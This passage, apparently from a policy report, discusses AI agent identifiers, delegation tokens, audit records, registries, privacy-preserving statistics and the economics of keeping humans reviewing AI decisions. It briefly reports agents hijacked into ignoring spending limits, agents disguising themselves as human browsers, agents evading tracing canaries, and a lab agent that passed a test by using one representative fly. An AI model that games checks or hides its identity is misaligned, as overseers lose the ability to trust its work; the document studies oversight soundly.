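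Each AI company holds only part of the information that would reveal these patterns. Anthropic can count what its customers delegate to Claude, but not what the same customers delegate to a rival's model. Adding up activity across companies requires records in a common form and labels that show which records belong together. Alan Chan, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, has worked out much of the design for these records and labels with several groups of co-authors, though mainly for purposes such as tracing the person behind a scam. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) explicitly excludes more diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment, so using these designs to measure total delegation goes beyond the paper's scope.

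### What an agent identifier refers to

An agent identifier is a label that links a running AI agent to information such as who is responsible for it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares it to an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to look up that plane's maintenance history. The proposed ID combines a unique string of characters with "attributes", which might include the company that runs the agent, safety test results, past incidents, and any other agents it has started.

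The string could refer to a model, a customer's account or a single running copy of an agent, which researchers call an instance.

| The identifier names | What it helps to find out | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A model | How much activity depends on one AI company | Who is using the model |
| An account | Which person or organisation is responsible | Which of the account's agents acted |
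| An instance | Which agent did what | Earlier and later agents that did the same job |

Chan and colleagues choose to assign IDs to instances, which for a chatbot roughly means individual chat sessions. Two copies of the same model can behave very differently if their users give them different instructions or an attacker hijacks one of them. But many instances last only minutes, so the number of instances would be a poor measure of delegation. An instance's ID also has to identify the model and the account to be useful for calculating totals.

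It should also name the agent that started the instance. Suppose someone tells an agent to run an influence campaign, and the agent creates a thousand others that each target one person. Each of the thousand looks insignificant until an investigator can trace them all to the same origin. Engineers have not always distinguished the identity of a piece of software from that of a particular running copy, as Flanagan (2026) notes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*

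An identifier is also useless if anyone can fake it. An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge a new one, or copy a genuine ID onto a different agent. The encryption that protects ordinary websites prevents alteration along the way. Digital signatures expose forgeries, because only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature, while anyone can check it with the matching public key. Preventing copying is harder and requires a signature that ties the ID to what the agent sends.

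A valid signature proves who issued an ID, but the issuer may be careless or dishonest. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. One study found that websites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate. A certificate stating that a human reviews an agent's payments could be just as unreliable.

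### Recording who gave an agent its authority

Suppose the bank's office manager asks an AI agent to buy 50 chairs for at most $10,000. The shop needs to know that the agent acts for the bank and is allowed to spend that much. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes proving both by extending OpenID Connect, a protocol that lets people log in to many websites with one account.

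The manager first logs in to an identity provider, which issues a token (a small signed file) with information about the manager. The manager then registers the agent with the same provider, and a second token describes the agent. Finally, the manager signs a delegation token that refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and when the permission expires. The shop can check all three tokens with the identity provider before it accepts an order.

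The delegation token is only as effective as the limits in it. An instruction such as "don't overspend" is open to interpretation, and an attacker might persuade the agent to ignore it. South and colleagues prefer precise limits on resources, such as a payment account with a $10,000 cap, because ordinary software can enforce them even if someone has tricked the agent. They suggest that a language model translate the manager's request into such limits, which the manager then approves. They also warn of "prompt fatigue", in which people who receive too many permission requests grant them without proper review. A manager's signature on a token therefore does not prove that the manager considered it carefully.

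The purchasing agent now finds that another company's sourcing agent can get better prices, and hires it with permission to spend up to $9,000 on chairs. *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, argues that each such delegation should only be able to narrow authority. Existing tokens usually contain a fixed list of permissions, and the shop often has to trust that the company issuing them stopped the second agent from getting more authority than the first.

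Even if an agent always delegates less authority than it has, the agents it delegates to can together exceed its limit. If the purchasing agent hires three sourcing agents and gives each a $9,000 limit, they could spend $27,000 between them. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes checking each transaction against an overall limit as well as its own. The system would reserve the amount, then issue a credential that works only once. A bank could use the same method to limit its agents' total monthly spending.

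### Following one purchase through the records

An activity record is a log of what an AI agent did, when and on whose behalf. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, propose that the user, the agents and the service each record their own part of a transaction. All the records carry the same trace identifier, a code that passes from one participant to the next. The purchase of the chairs might produce these four:

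| Who keeps the record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| The manager's software | A request for 50 returnable office chairs, at most $10,000 |
| The purchasing agent | The hiring of a sourcing agent to buy 50 office chairs, at most $9,000 |
| The sourcing agent | An order for 50 office chairs from the shop |
| The shop | The sale of 50 non-returnable chairs for $8,500 |

If the manager later wants a refund, these records show that the purchasing agent left out the word "returnable" when it hired the sourcing agent. Kühlewind and Birkholz describe a similar case in which a user asks for a cheap flight and gets a non-cancellable business-class ticket after three agents have handled the request. Without linked records, the user cannot tell which agent was at fault.

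A company that keeps the only record of its agents' actions could change it after a dispute. Kühlewind and Birkholz therefore suggest that a separate party store the records, and that an independent log issue receipts so that nobody can later deny a record existed. They also allow companies to store their own agents' records, which is simpler but requires more trust. In July 2026 the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), but held one at its San Francisco meeting later that year. Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture is still a draft without formal standing.

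Payment companies have made more progress. *Provable Authority* describes a Google protocol in which the user's signed authorisation is valid only for a particular transaction, and a Visa protocol that lets merchants authenticate agents. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have developed a standard for checkout by agents. Purchases may therefore be the first kind of delegation that anyone can count reliably. But an agent that drafts a bank's lending policy spends no money, so it would not appear in payment records even if it had far more influence than an agent that buys office chairs.

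Log retention is another obstacle. Slow changes become visible only if companies keep records for years, but some AI companies promise business customers not to log agents' inputs and outputs.

### Who would run a registry?

An agent registry is a searchable list of information about identified AI agents. "Visibility into AI Agents", by Chan and colleagues, leaves open whether one should exist. If one did, different parties would need different parts of it. A shop selling to a purchasing agent would need to confirm the agent's authority and know where to send a complaint, but wouldn't need the name of the office manager who uses the agent. A court might need the name, and a statistics office would need only totals. The paper suggests limiting how much detail and how many records each party can access. Someone investigating a particular user might first have to justify the request to an independent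 adjudicator.

Estonia is preparing a shared national register of AI agents. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on November 12 that would let people register an "agent code" for software acting on their behalf. Authorities could look up the code to see whom an agent represents. The plan gives agents no legal personhood, despite headlines about legal rights for bots. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) describes it as an extension of the systems Estonians already use to prove their identity and delegate authority.

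Estonia's plan for registering AI agents will at first be open only to individuals, with one agent each, according to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026). An earlier version included companies and allowed several agents per person. The narrower version is easier to test, but it would leave out banks and other companies, whose delegation to AI matters most for gradual disempowerment. Cybernetica, a company that helped design Estonia's digital government, sent 11 pages of criticism. Its development manager, Arne Ansper, said registration alone would not make an agent secure, and agents also need authentication and signatures as strong as those of a national ID card.

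China has issued seven national standards for how AI agents identify themselves, find each other, collaborate and use tools (Li, 2026, *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem*). The standards aim to create a single identity system for all agents, according to Cao (2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). The Chinese news outlet Jiemian describes the standards as guidance (2026, *给“AI”发身份证，国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布*), so companies may be free to ignore them.

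The United States is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the standards agency NIST published a draft paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a project that would adapt existing login standards and trace each action to the person who delegated it (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). In August, US intelligence official Doug Cossa said the government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies (PYMNTS, *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents*, 2026).

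A single registry would give its operator a lot of power. If people came to rely on agents to deal with banks and public offices, a government could shut out a critic by cancelling one entry. Kulveit and colleagues warned that a remedy in one part of society can create a problem in another, and a registry meant to protect human influence could do that. South and colleagues describe credentials that a shop can check without always going through one central provider. This would spread control among several issuers, but nobody would have a complete list of agents to count.

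### What agents disclose now

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the newest edition of the index, shows that companies are far from implementing any of these designs. It examined 30 prominent agents available at the end of 2025, using public documents and correspondence with developers.

| What the researchers found | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
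| A stable software name and network addresses that websites can check | 7 |
| Web traffic that imitates a person using the Chrome browser | 6 |
| A cryptographic signature on each web request | 1 |
| Detailed records of the agent's actions for users | 10 |
| No usage monitoring, or only a notice when users reach a limit | 12 |

OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent was the only agent that signed its requests. Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and only four companies sent substantive comments on the entries, so some agents may do more than their documentation shows. Several companies have also released new products since. The Index shows that almost all the agents rely on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, a pattern that separate reviews would miss. But it counts products, so an agent with a thousand users has the same weight as one with a hundred million.

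Companies have reasons not to identify their agents. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest item bypasses advertisements, so a shop that recognises it may block it. Amazon threatened legal action against the AI company Perplexity because its Comet browser did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argues that an AI assistant works like a human one. As long as agents are treated worse when they are labelled honestly, voluntary registration will probably miss many of them.

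People who use agents for crime have even less reason to register. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace an agent that carries no identifier. Investigators place distinctive wording, called a canary, where the agent will read it, and the AI company then searches its records for that wording. Simple canaries worked almost perfectly when nobody tried to evade them. More complex ones rely on meaning rather than exact words, so an agent that filters them out also does its task less well. The method doesn't work when someone runs a freely downloadable model at home, because no AI company has records to search. Chan and colleagues suggest that cloud computing companies could at least notice very large deployments.

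Unregistered agents are less of a problem for estimating totals than for catching criminals. If 5% of agents don't register, an estimate of AI's share of purchasing will be slightly too low, but a scammer's agent will almost certainly be among that 5%. Trends are easier to distort than totals, because if a new rule persuades many existing agents to register, delegation will appear to jump when only registration has increased.

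### What the totals could reveal

Suppose a statistics office collects a month of purchasing records from 200 banks. The banks made 50,000 purchases worth $400 million. AI agents made 35,000 of them, worth $120 million. AI agents therefore made 70% of purchases by number but only 30% by value, which suggests that people still make most of the large ones. Publishing only one of these percentages would mislead people about how much the banks have delegated.

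Calculating AI's share of a function also requires a count of what people do without agents, which a registry of agents does not contain. The shops' sales records can provide this count if they distinguish purchases made by people from those made by agents. Chan and colleagues propose separate "agent channels", through which agents would reach a website or payment service apart from human customers. One benefit they list is transaction data that could show the economic effects of agents. The office must also avoid counting the same chairs twice when two agents worked on the order. The shared trace identifier prevents this if both companies pass it on.

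The records would show dependence on a single provider that the banks might not notice. A bank's purchasing agent may run on one company's model while the sourcing agent it hired runs on another's. If the second company's model is used in 28,000 of the 35,000 purchases, its failure could disrupt 80% of them, including purchases by banks that have no contract with that company.

If the office also had the time of each action, it could see whether agents take similar actions at about the same time. "Visibility into AI Agents" suggests, for example, that correlated price changes could indicate collusion between agents. The agents could equally be responding to the same news. If agents that share a model react the same way and agents on other models do not, the shared model is the more likely cause.

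The number of human approvals per thousand actions would be a rough measure of oversight. Suppose the banks' agents carried out two million actions during the month, and people approved 10,000 of them, or five per thousand. If a year later people approve 12,000 out of four million, the rate has fallen to three per thousand even though people are approving more actions. The rate would also fall if agents split the same work into smaller steps, so it makes sense to count only significant actions, such as payments and contracts. Even then, the rate could hold steady while people approve actions carelessly.

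These figures also help with a practical problem. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents can record their own activity in detail but work at a speed and scale that defy traditional monitoring. A person who spent one minute on each of the two million actions would need more than 33,000 hours, which is a month's work for about 200 people. Totals let a small office decide which records deserve a closer look. (The cost of that closer look is a separate problem.)

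### Adding up records without exposing people

Records of what agents do can reveal more about people than their browsing history does. Flanagan gives the example of someone who tells an agent to find a flight that accommodates a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal much less. Services that see the same agent identifier can also combine what they know about the agent's user. One remedy is to give each service a different identifier and let only a trusted intermediary link the identifiers.

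Totals can expose people too. Suppose the statistics office reports that agents in a village sought debt advice for 40 people in May and 41 in June, and everyone knows that only one person moved in. The neighbours can guess who the extra person is. Chan and colleagues suggest using differential privacy, which adds random noise to each published figure. It guarantees that including any one person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most e^ε, where a smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy. For a common type of noise, called Laplace noise,

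average error = c / ε,

where c is the most that one person can add to the total. If each person counts once and ε = 0.5, the published figure will be wrong by 2 on average. That hardly affects a total of 12,000 but makes a total of 3 almost useless.

Agents make this harder because one person's agents may carry out hundreds of actions. If someone can add 500 actions to a total, the average error rises to 1,000. The office could count at most 20 actions per person, which would reduce the error to 40 but understate the activity of heavy users. Privacy also weakens with each figure published. One figure with ε = 0.5 lets a person's data change the probability of a result by a factor of up to about 1.6, while ten such figures together allow up to about 148.

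Differential privacy protects the published figures, but someone may still hold the original records. Secure aggregation lets an office learn a total without seeing the numbers behind it. Suppose banks A, B and C made 40, 70 and 90 purchases through agents. Each pair of banks secretly agrees on a random number, which the first bank adds to its figure and the second subtracts. If A and B agree on 500, A and C on 200, and B and C on 300, the banks report 740, −130 and −410. No single report reveals a bank's figure, but the random numbers cancel out when the reports are added, which gives the correct total of 200.

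Secure aggregation would reduce the power of whoever runs the system, since there would be no central database to search or steal. It would also hide errors. The office could not tell if bank B understated its figure, and it could not use trace identifiers to remove purchases that two banks had both reported. Regulators would still need the right to inspect some of the original records.

### What happened when finance tried this

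Financial regulators faced a similar problem in 2008. Banks had made enormous numbers of derivatives contracts (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as a share price or an interest rate), many of them privately. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, regulators struggled to work out who owed what to whom, partly because different databases listed the same company under different names.

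In 2009 the leaders of the G20 group of large economies agreed that firms should report these contracts to central databases called trade repositories. Regulators also created the legal entity identifier, a 20-character code for each company that takes part in financial transactions. A public database links each code to the company's name, address and, in many cases, parent company. For AI agents, activity records correspond to the trade reports, and the agent or organisation that started an instance corresponds to the parent company. "Visibility into AI Agents" mentions a related practice at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, which collects identifying information on large traders so that it can add up their positions across accounts and brokers.

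The foundation that manages the legal entity identifier wants to extend it to AI agents that make payments. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) describes the foundation's proposal, in which a verifiable version of the identifier would establish which organisation sent an agent. This would suit short-lived agents, because organisations last for years and a registry could list them instead of every instance. Rules like those in finance could also address the problem of unregistered agents. Under European rules that took effect in 2018, investment firms had to obtain the identifier from corporate clients before trading for them, which gave companies a strong reason to get one. Chan and colleagues recommend a milder approach for AI, in which agents without IDs could still use services but might face limits on how often.

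The evidence that the reforms improved oversight is mixed. In 2012 the bank JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades by an employee nicknamed the London Whale. The following year CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia said that the agency's staff could not find those trades in the data that firms had reported. The firms had used inconsistent formats, and the files overwhelmed the agency's computers. In Europe, where both sides of a contract must report it, many pairs of reports failed to match for years. A statistics office would have the same trouble if the records of the chairs used four different formats.

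The data later became more useful. Economists at the Bank of England used it to reconstruct trading in currency derivatives after Switzerland suddenly stopped limiting the value of the franc in January 2015. But the investment firm Archegos still built up huge positions through several banks, each of which saw mainly its own part. Its collapse in March 2021 cost the banks more than $10 billion. The US did not require firms to report the type of contract involved until that November. European regulators had reports on some of the contracts, and their analysts later used them to trace how the positions had grown.

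These cases show that regulators can have the relevant records and still fail to act in time, though we can't tell from them how many failures the reports helped to prevent. For AI agents, a government would have to decide in advance which totals require a response and who must respond. For example, if one company's model handled more than half of all lending decisions, the banks might have to show that they could keep lending without it.

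## Why does human oversight cost more as AI improves, and can the cost be cut?

Activity records can show which of a bank's loan decisions deserve a closer look, but someone still has to review them. Suppose the bank hires a reviewer to check the AI's decisions before they take effect. Checking a file properly takes effort that the reviewer values at $1. The bank can't see how hard the reviewer concentrates, so it pays a bonus whenever the final decision is correct.

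If the AI gets one decision in ten wrong, a reviewer who approves everything still earns the bonus nine times in ten. A reviewer who catches every error earns it every time. Checking therefore adds a tenth of the bonus to the reviewer's average pay, and is worth the effort only if the bonus is at least $10. In general,

smallest bonus = cost of checking / AI's error rate.

The table adds the bank's side of the calculation, assuming that each wrong decision costs it $5,000.

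| AI's error rate | Smallest bonus per correct decision | Average loss that a check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 | $500 |
| 1% | $100 | $50 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $5 |

Below an error rate of about 1.4%, the bonus costs more than the errors it prevents, so the bank saves money by dropping the reviewer. The check itself takes only $1 of effort, however, so it would be worth doing until the error rate fell to 0.02%.

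Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, a firm in this position may delay adopting better AI, choose a less reliable system that keeps people alert, or rely entirely on AI and accept occasional failures. A firm that takes the last option gives up human oversight for sound financial reasons.

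The bonus has to be so large because the reviewer never owes the bank money. A $1,000 fine for each missed error would create the same incentive, and a reviewer who caught everything would never pay it. But few people would risk $1,000 on a task worth $1. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, provided the bank eventually discovers the error. The calculation also assumes a reviewer who does as little as possible, whereas a conscientious loan officer might check every file for an ordinary salary.

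*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to other payment rules. Any rule that pays a fixed amount per correct result costs at least C/p per task on average, where p is the AI's error rate and C is a constant that depends on how much effort the employer wants. Random spot checks don't lower this minimum, because a bank that verifies one file in twenty and pays only for those has to offer a bonus twenty times as large. For any other rule that rewards accuracy alone, the minimum is C × log(1/p), if reviewers care only about their average pay. When the error rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, this second minimum only triples, while C/p rises a hundredfold.

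Even the second minimum depends on the proof's strong assumption that one payment rule must keep reviewers working at every error rate. A bank could instead change its rule as the AI improved. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay a single bonus for 1,000 files without a mistake. A reviewer who approved everything would have a 37% chance of earning it, so a bonus of about $1,600 would make it worthwhile to check all 1,000. That is $1.60 per file instead of $1,000. However, the bank would have to find out whether all 1,000 decisions were right, which can take years with loans, and a reviewer who realised that one error had slipped through would have no reason to check the rest. Still, the paradox is most severe for simple bonuses, and an employer can reduce it somewhat by designing the payment differently.

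### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues propose a more practical remedy. In a small share of files, the bank replaces the AI's answer with one it knows is wrong, and it pays the reviewer a bonus for each planted error they correct. If the bank plants errors in 5% of files and pays $20 for each correction, checking a file earns a careful reviewer an average of $1 from the bank, however rarely the AI makes mistakes of its own.

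The bank can also choose how vigilant the reviewer is by adjusting the share of planted errors and the bonus. In one of the paper's examples, a reviewer who puts in effort e, between 0 and 1, catches that share of errors at a personal cost of e²/2. The reviewer's best effort equals the share of planted errors times the bonus. With 5% planted errors and a $16 bonus, that is 0.8, so the reviewer also catches 80% of the AI's real errors.

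This works only if reviewers can't recognise planted errors without doing the check. The bank could reuse the AI's past mistakes, which look natural but are in limited supply, or alter correct answers, which is easier but may leave a recognisable pattern. Numbers are especially hard to alter well, because a careful reviewer may reasonably accept a small change to a loan limit, while a large change is obvious without checking the file. The model also assumes that reviewers are rational, know the payment rule and all respond to it in the same way.

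Yin and colleagues tested the method on the task of estimating a statistic from labels that people check, using data from a US political survey and a study of proteins. Their full method, which also chose which items to send for checking, needed about 80% less money than the alternatives on the survey data and 70% less on the protein data. The reviewers were simulated using the model's own equations, so achieving these savings in practice depends on real people responding to bonuses as the model assumes.

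With planted errors, a person still decides every file, but the bank rewards reviewers only for catching errors whose right answers it already knows. A reviewer earns nothing for noticing that the lending policy itself is unfair, or for finding a kind of mistake that nobody thought to plant. And at an error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer would see more than fifty planted errors for every real one.

### Why competing firms drop review

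A worker may stop checking AI output even when the employer wants them to continue. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, delegate it to AI and check the result, or delegate it without checking. In the model, the benefit of a given amount of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate. Raising the AI's success rate from 65% to 95% lowers its error rate from 35% to 5%, which cuts the benefit of checking to a seventh, while the effort stays the same.

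The model predicts sudden changes in behaviour, so of two workers with almost the same ability, one may do everything by hand and the other may delegate everything. Better AI can also make workers who are poor at checking less valuable to their employer, because they start to delegate tasks they used to do well themselves. Huang and colleagues find that rewarding visible checking makes more workers check, but this requires a reliable sign of effort. The time a file stays open on a screen, for example, is easy to fake.

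Huang and colleagues illustrate their model with data from a clinician who read chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts' full diagnosis in 17 of 38 cases when working alone and in 15 when working with AI, but took about a third less time with AI. The two-case difference is too small to show that AI made the clinician less accurate, and Huang and colleagues use the data only to show how one could fit the model.

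People can check even less when they overrate an AI system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) shows mathematically that a larger and better system can then make the joint results worse, because people withdraw too much of their own effort. Qi and Wang suggest correcting workers' beliefs or charging workers part of the AI's cost. Correcting beliefs would raise effort only to the level that accurate beliefs justify, which can be low, as the contracting paradox shows.

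These models leave out rival firms, which Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, consider. They argue that computing power keeps making it cheaper to automate work, while the cost of verifying that work depends on human time and experience. A firm chooses its verification budget to minimise

cost of checking + ℓ × harm from unchecked work,

where ℓ describes how much of that harm the firm pays for.

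Suppose a bank's AI gets 1% of loan decisions wrong, each wrong decision does $5,000 of harm, and a check that would catch the error costs $8 per file. Checking prevents $50 of harm per file on average, so a bank that paid for all the harm would check. If customers and taxpayers bear 90% of the harm, checking saves the bank only $5 and costs it $8. A rival that drops review then gains $3 per file, which it can use to offer cheaper loans. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms cut verification to the minimum as ℓ, the share of the harm they bear, approaches zero.

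This is a specific mechanism by which competition could put firms that insist on human oversight at a disadvantage, as Kulveit and colleagues claim it does. The claim fails if courts, insurers or regulators make the bank pay for most of the harm, because the careful bank then has the lower costs. Catalini and colleagues expect firms in that situation to compete by guaranteeing their results, which would make verification a selling point. Their paper is purely theoretical and has no data on how much of the harm firms pay for today.

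*Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) applies similar reasoning to work that firms assemble from outside suppliers. AI agents reduce the cost of assembling the work more than the cost of defending the result to a client or regulator. According to the paper, this gap should narrow where the result is hard to defend only because good evaluation tools are lacking.

### Checking fewer files

The simplest way to reduce review work is to check a random sample, which detects common faults well but often misses rare ones. If the bank reviews 500 of 10,000 decisions, it cuts the work by 95%. But at an error rate of 0.1%, ten of the 10,000 decisions are wrong, and the sample has about a 60% chance of containing none of them.

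It also changes what people decide, because nobody reviews the other 9,500 applicants before they get their answer. The reviewers can still discover that the system treats some group badly and, if they have the authority, have the bank correct it. In Manheim and Homewood's terms, the bank keeps some oversight but gives up control over most individual decisions. Reviewers who handle few cases may also lose their skill, and *The Institutional Window* (2026) calculates that more reliable AI increases the share of cases they must work themselves to keep that skill.

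A second method is to inspect further only after a warning sign. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies a customer who pays an AI company for answers but can't see whether the company uses a cheaper model. The customer first looks at a free but crude signal, then decides whether to pay for a better evaluation. In a test with question-answering data, the crude signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. Under the best contract, the customer sent only short answers to human evaluators, paid $0.47 for each one they judged good, and paid $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. The customer gained 14% more than under the best contract without this second step.

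The result depends on assumed prices and old models, and it concerns an AI company's incentive to cut corners rather than a human reviewer's. The principle may help the bank more than one would expect from the 14% figure. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 files have a warning sign, such as missing documents or low AI confidence, and these contain eight of the ten errors. A random sample of 1,000 files would contain one error on average. The error rate among the selected files is 0.8%, so the smallest accuracy bonus falls from $1,000 to $125. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative draws a similar lesson from Bastani and Cachon, advising firms to prefer AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks over AI that is equally reliable at everything.

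Selective inspection misses errors that the AI makes confidently and in files that look ordinary. People still decide the selected cases, but whoever designs the warning sign determines which cases they see. If the AI system chooses the cases, it gains the kind of control over the agenda that Moon and Boudreaux describe.

In theory, random inspection could become almost free. Saig and colleagues show that a customer who can promise any payment always saves money by inspecting less often and paying proportionally more when an inspection goes well. At the extreme, this means offering a tiny chance of a vast payment, which no real worker or company would accept. A sensible budget therefore has to include a meaningful number of inspections.

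### What overseeing an agent takes in practice

These calculations treat a check as a single action with a known cost. Passi and Singh (2026) found in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseeing an AI agent is harder to define. In fieldwork for the research institute Data & Society, they observed a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex perform ordinary research tasks.

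One task used recordings of fruit flies under a light that switched on and off. The agent had to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. Its answers were close enough to pass the test, but the researchers found that it had used a single fly, which happened to move at about the average speed, to represent the whole group. A reviewer who checked only the result would have approved a method that could fail on the next recording.

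Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The work used two programming languages, one of which counts from zero and the other from one. An agent that overlooked this would attach every label to the wrong video frame. The program would still run without errors, and the graph would look plausible.

Passi and Singh conclude that a person overseeing an AI agent needs to know what it can do, see clearly what it is doing, control its behaviour, and be able to intervene in time. The agents they observed more often gave people a way to intervene than the knowledge or clear view of the agent's actions, without which it is hard to tell when to intervene.

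A full record of the agent's actions doesn't solve this problem. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents answered a question about the birthplaces of US presidents. They exchanged 90 messages, and the 7,230-word log would take about half an hour to read. Watching the agents as they work adds time pressure. Giving them detailed instructions beforehand can prevent some errors, but someone has to anticipate those errors, and if the instructions are detailed enough, that person has already done much of the task.

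The fieldwork describes one laboratory, so it can't show how often agents fail in these ways. People there had time to investigate test runs afterwards, yet even experts looking for faults could at first mistake flawed work for a success. A loan officer with hundreds of files a day has less chance of noticing a flaw. Passi and Singh warn that such people may become "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures they had no real means of preventing. They recommend that employers name who may halt an agent or demand a rerun, and give those people paid time and training to do it.

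### Making each check cheaper

If checking is the expensive part, designers can try to make the AI's work easier to check. For each refusal, the bank's system could show the three facts that mattered most, each with a link to its source document. If this cuts the effort cost of a check from $1 to 10 cents, the smallest accuracy bonus at an error rate of 0.1% falls from $1,000 to $100. But another tenfold fall in the error rate, to 0.01%, would push the bonus back up to $1,000.

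In the biology laboratory, a researcher could check within seconds whether the agent was tracking the right thing by plotting the movement of a fly's left and right legs, which alternate when it walks. But the plot would look normal even if every label were one frame off, so a convenient display can make some errors obvious while leaving others hidden. Passi and Singh also warn that AI systems' explanations of their own actions are often incomplete or wrong. The three facts on the loan officer's screen would therefore have to be the ones that determined the result, not a plausible account that the AI wrote afterwards.

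An officer who gets an honest, readable summary can still decide the case, perhaps better than before. The danger is that the officer sees only what the summary includes. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first AI products to spread widely produced output that people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code. Longer and more consequential tasks are harder to present in a form that people can check so quickly.

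AI can also help the reviewer. Catalini and colleagues recommend tools that condense an agent's behaviour into signals an expert can interpret, and they see such tools as the main way for human verification to keep up. They are much more critical of letting AI do the verifying, because similar systems tend to miss the same things. Suppose the AI makes 1,000 errors in a million decisions, and a second AI catches 90% of the errors it can detect. If it can detect all of them, 100 remain. If it shares the blind spot behind half of them, it catches only 450 and 550 remain, though the bank may believe that only 100 do.

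The contracting paradox gives another reason to distinguish these two kinds of help. A tool that finds the relevant page in a loan file makes checking easier for the officer and leaves the decision with them. A second AI that removes 90% of errors before the officer sees the files lowers the error rate from 0.1% to 0.01%, and the smallest accuracy bonus rises to $10,000. The bank's decisions improve, but the officer has even less reason to read the files. The second AI may therefore be a good way to avoid mistakes, but not to keep a person involved.

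Catalini and colleagues suggest that the system fall back on a cautious default for work that nobody can afford to verify. The bank's AI might apply a simple published rule to such applications instead of its own complex assessment. This saves the cost of review and limits the damage, and people still make some of the decisions because they write the rule.

### What the law requires

European law already gives people some right to a human decision. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since May 2018, restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them in some cases, such as when a contract requires them or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally demand human intervention and contest the result. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision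 if the lender relies on it heavily. Guidelines from European data protection authorities add that token human involvement isn't enough, and that the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 goes further for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. An organisation that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as lending.

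The United States has no comparable general law. A White House memorandum of April 2025 required federal agencies to ensure human oversight of their "high-impact" AI and gave them a year to put its safeguards in place, but it doesn't apply to private banks.

These European rules describe what a reviewer must be able to do, but not how long a review should take or what share of errors it should catch. A bank could appoint a trained officer with full authority to override the AI, then set a workload and a bonus that encourage approving everything. Regulators could close part of this gap by asking banks what share of planted errors their reviewers catch. Fines would also help by raising ℓ, the part of the harm the bank pays for.

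### AI that complements people

All these methods try to keep a person attentive to work that AI has already done. Raymond Douglas, who wrote "Gradual Disempowerment" with Kulveit and colleagues, would prefer developers to build AI that works with people. In a later post on research projects, Douglas argues that the industry is aiming for agents that replace people partly because they are easier to develop. Training an AI to produce something that looks finished is simpler than training it to ask a question at the right moment, and tests with real users are expensive. Douglas proposes better interfaces for working with AI, and benchmarks that score a person and an AI as a team so that developers compete to improve the team's result.

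One reader of the post replied that full automation would still arrive, only slightly later, and asked why a short period of more productive human work would matter. Douglas agreed that full automation is the likely default. But there may be a period when AI alone outperforms people and a person working with AI outperforms both, and Douglas thinks society could use that time for especially valuable work. The period would last longer if human-AI teams became effective sooner and people stayed useful for longer.

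The reader doubted that this would delay much, because the best way to make AI more helpful to people is often to make it more capable in general, which also brings full automation closer, and because useful products attract more investment. Douglas conceded that complementary AI makes the problem worse in some ways, but guessed that a solution would need it anyway. Another reader objected that firms gain very little from automating 90% of a task, because most of the value comes from no longer needing a person at all.

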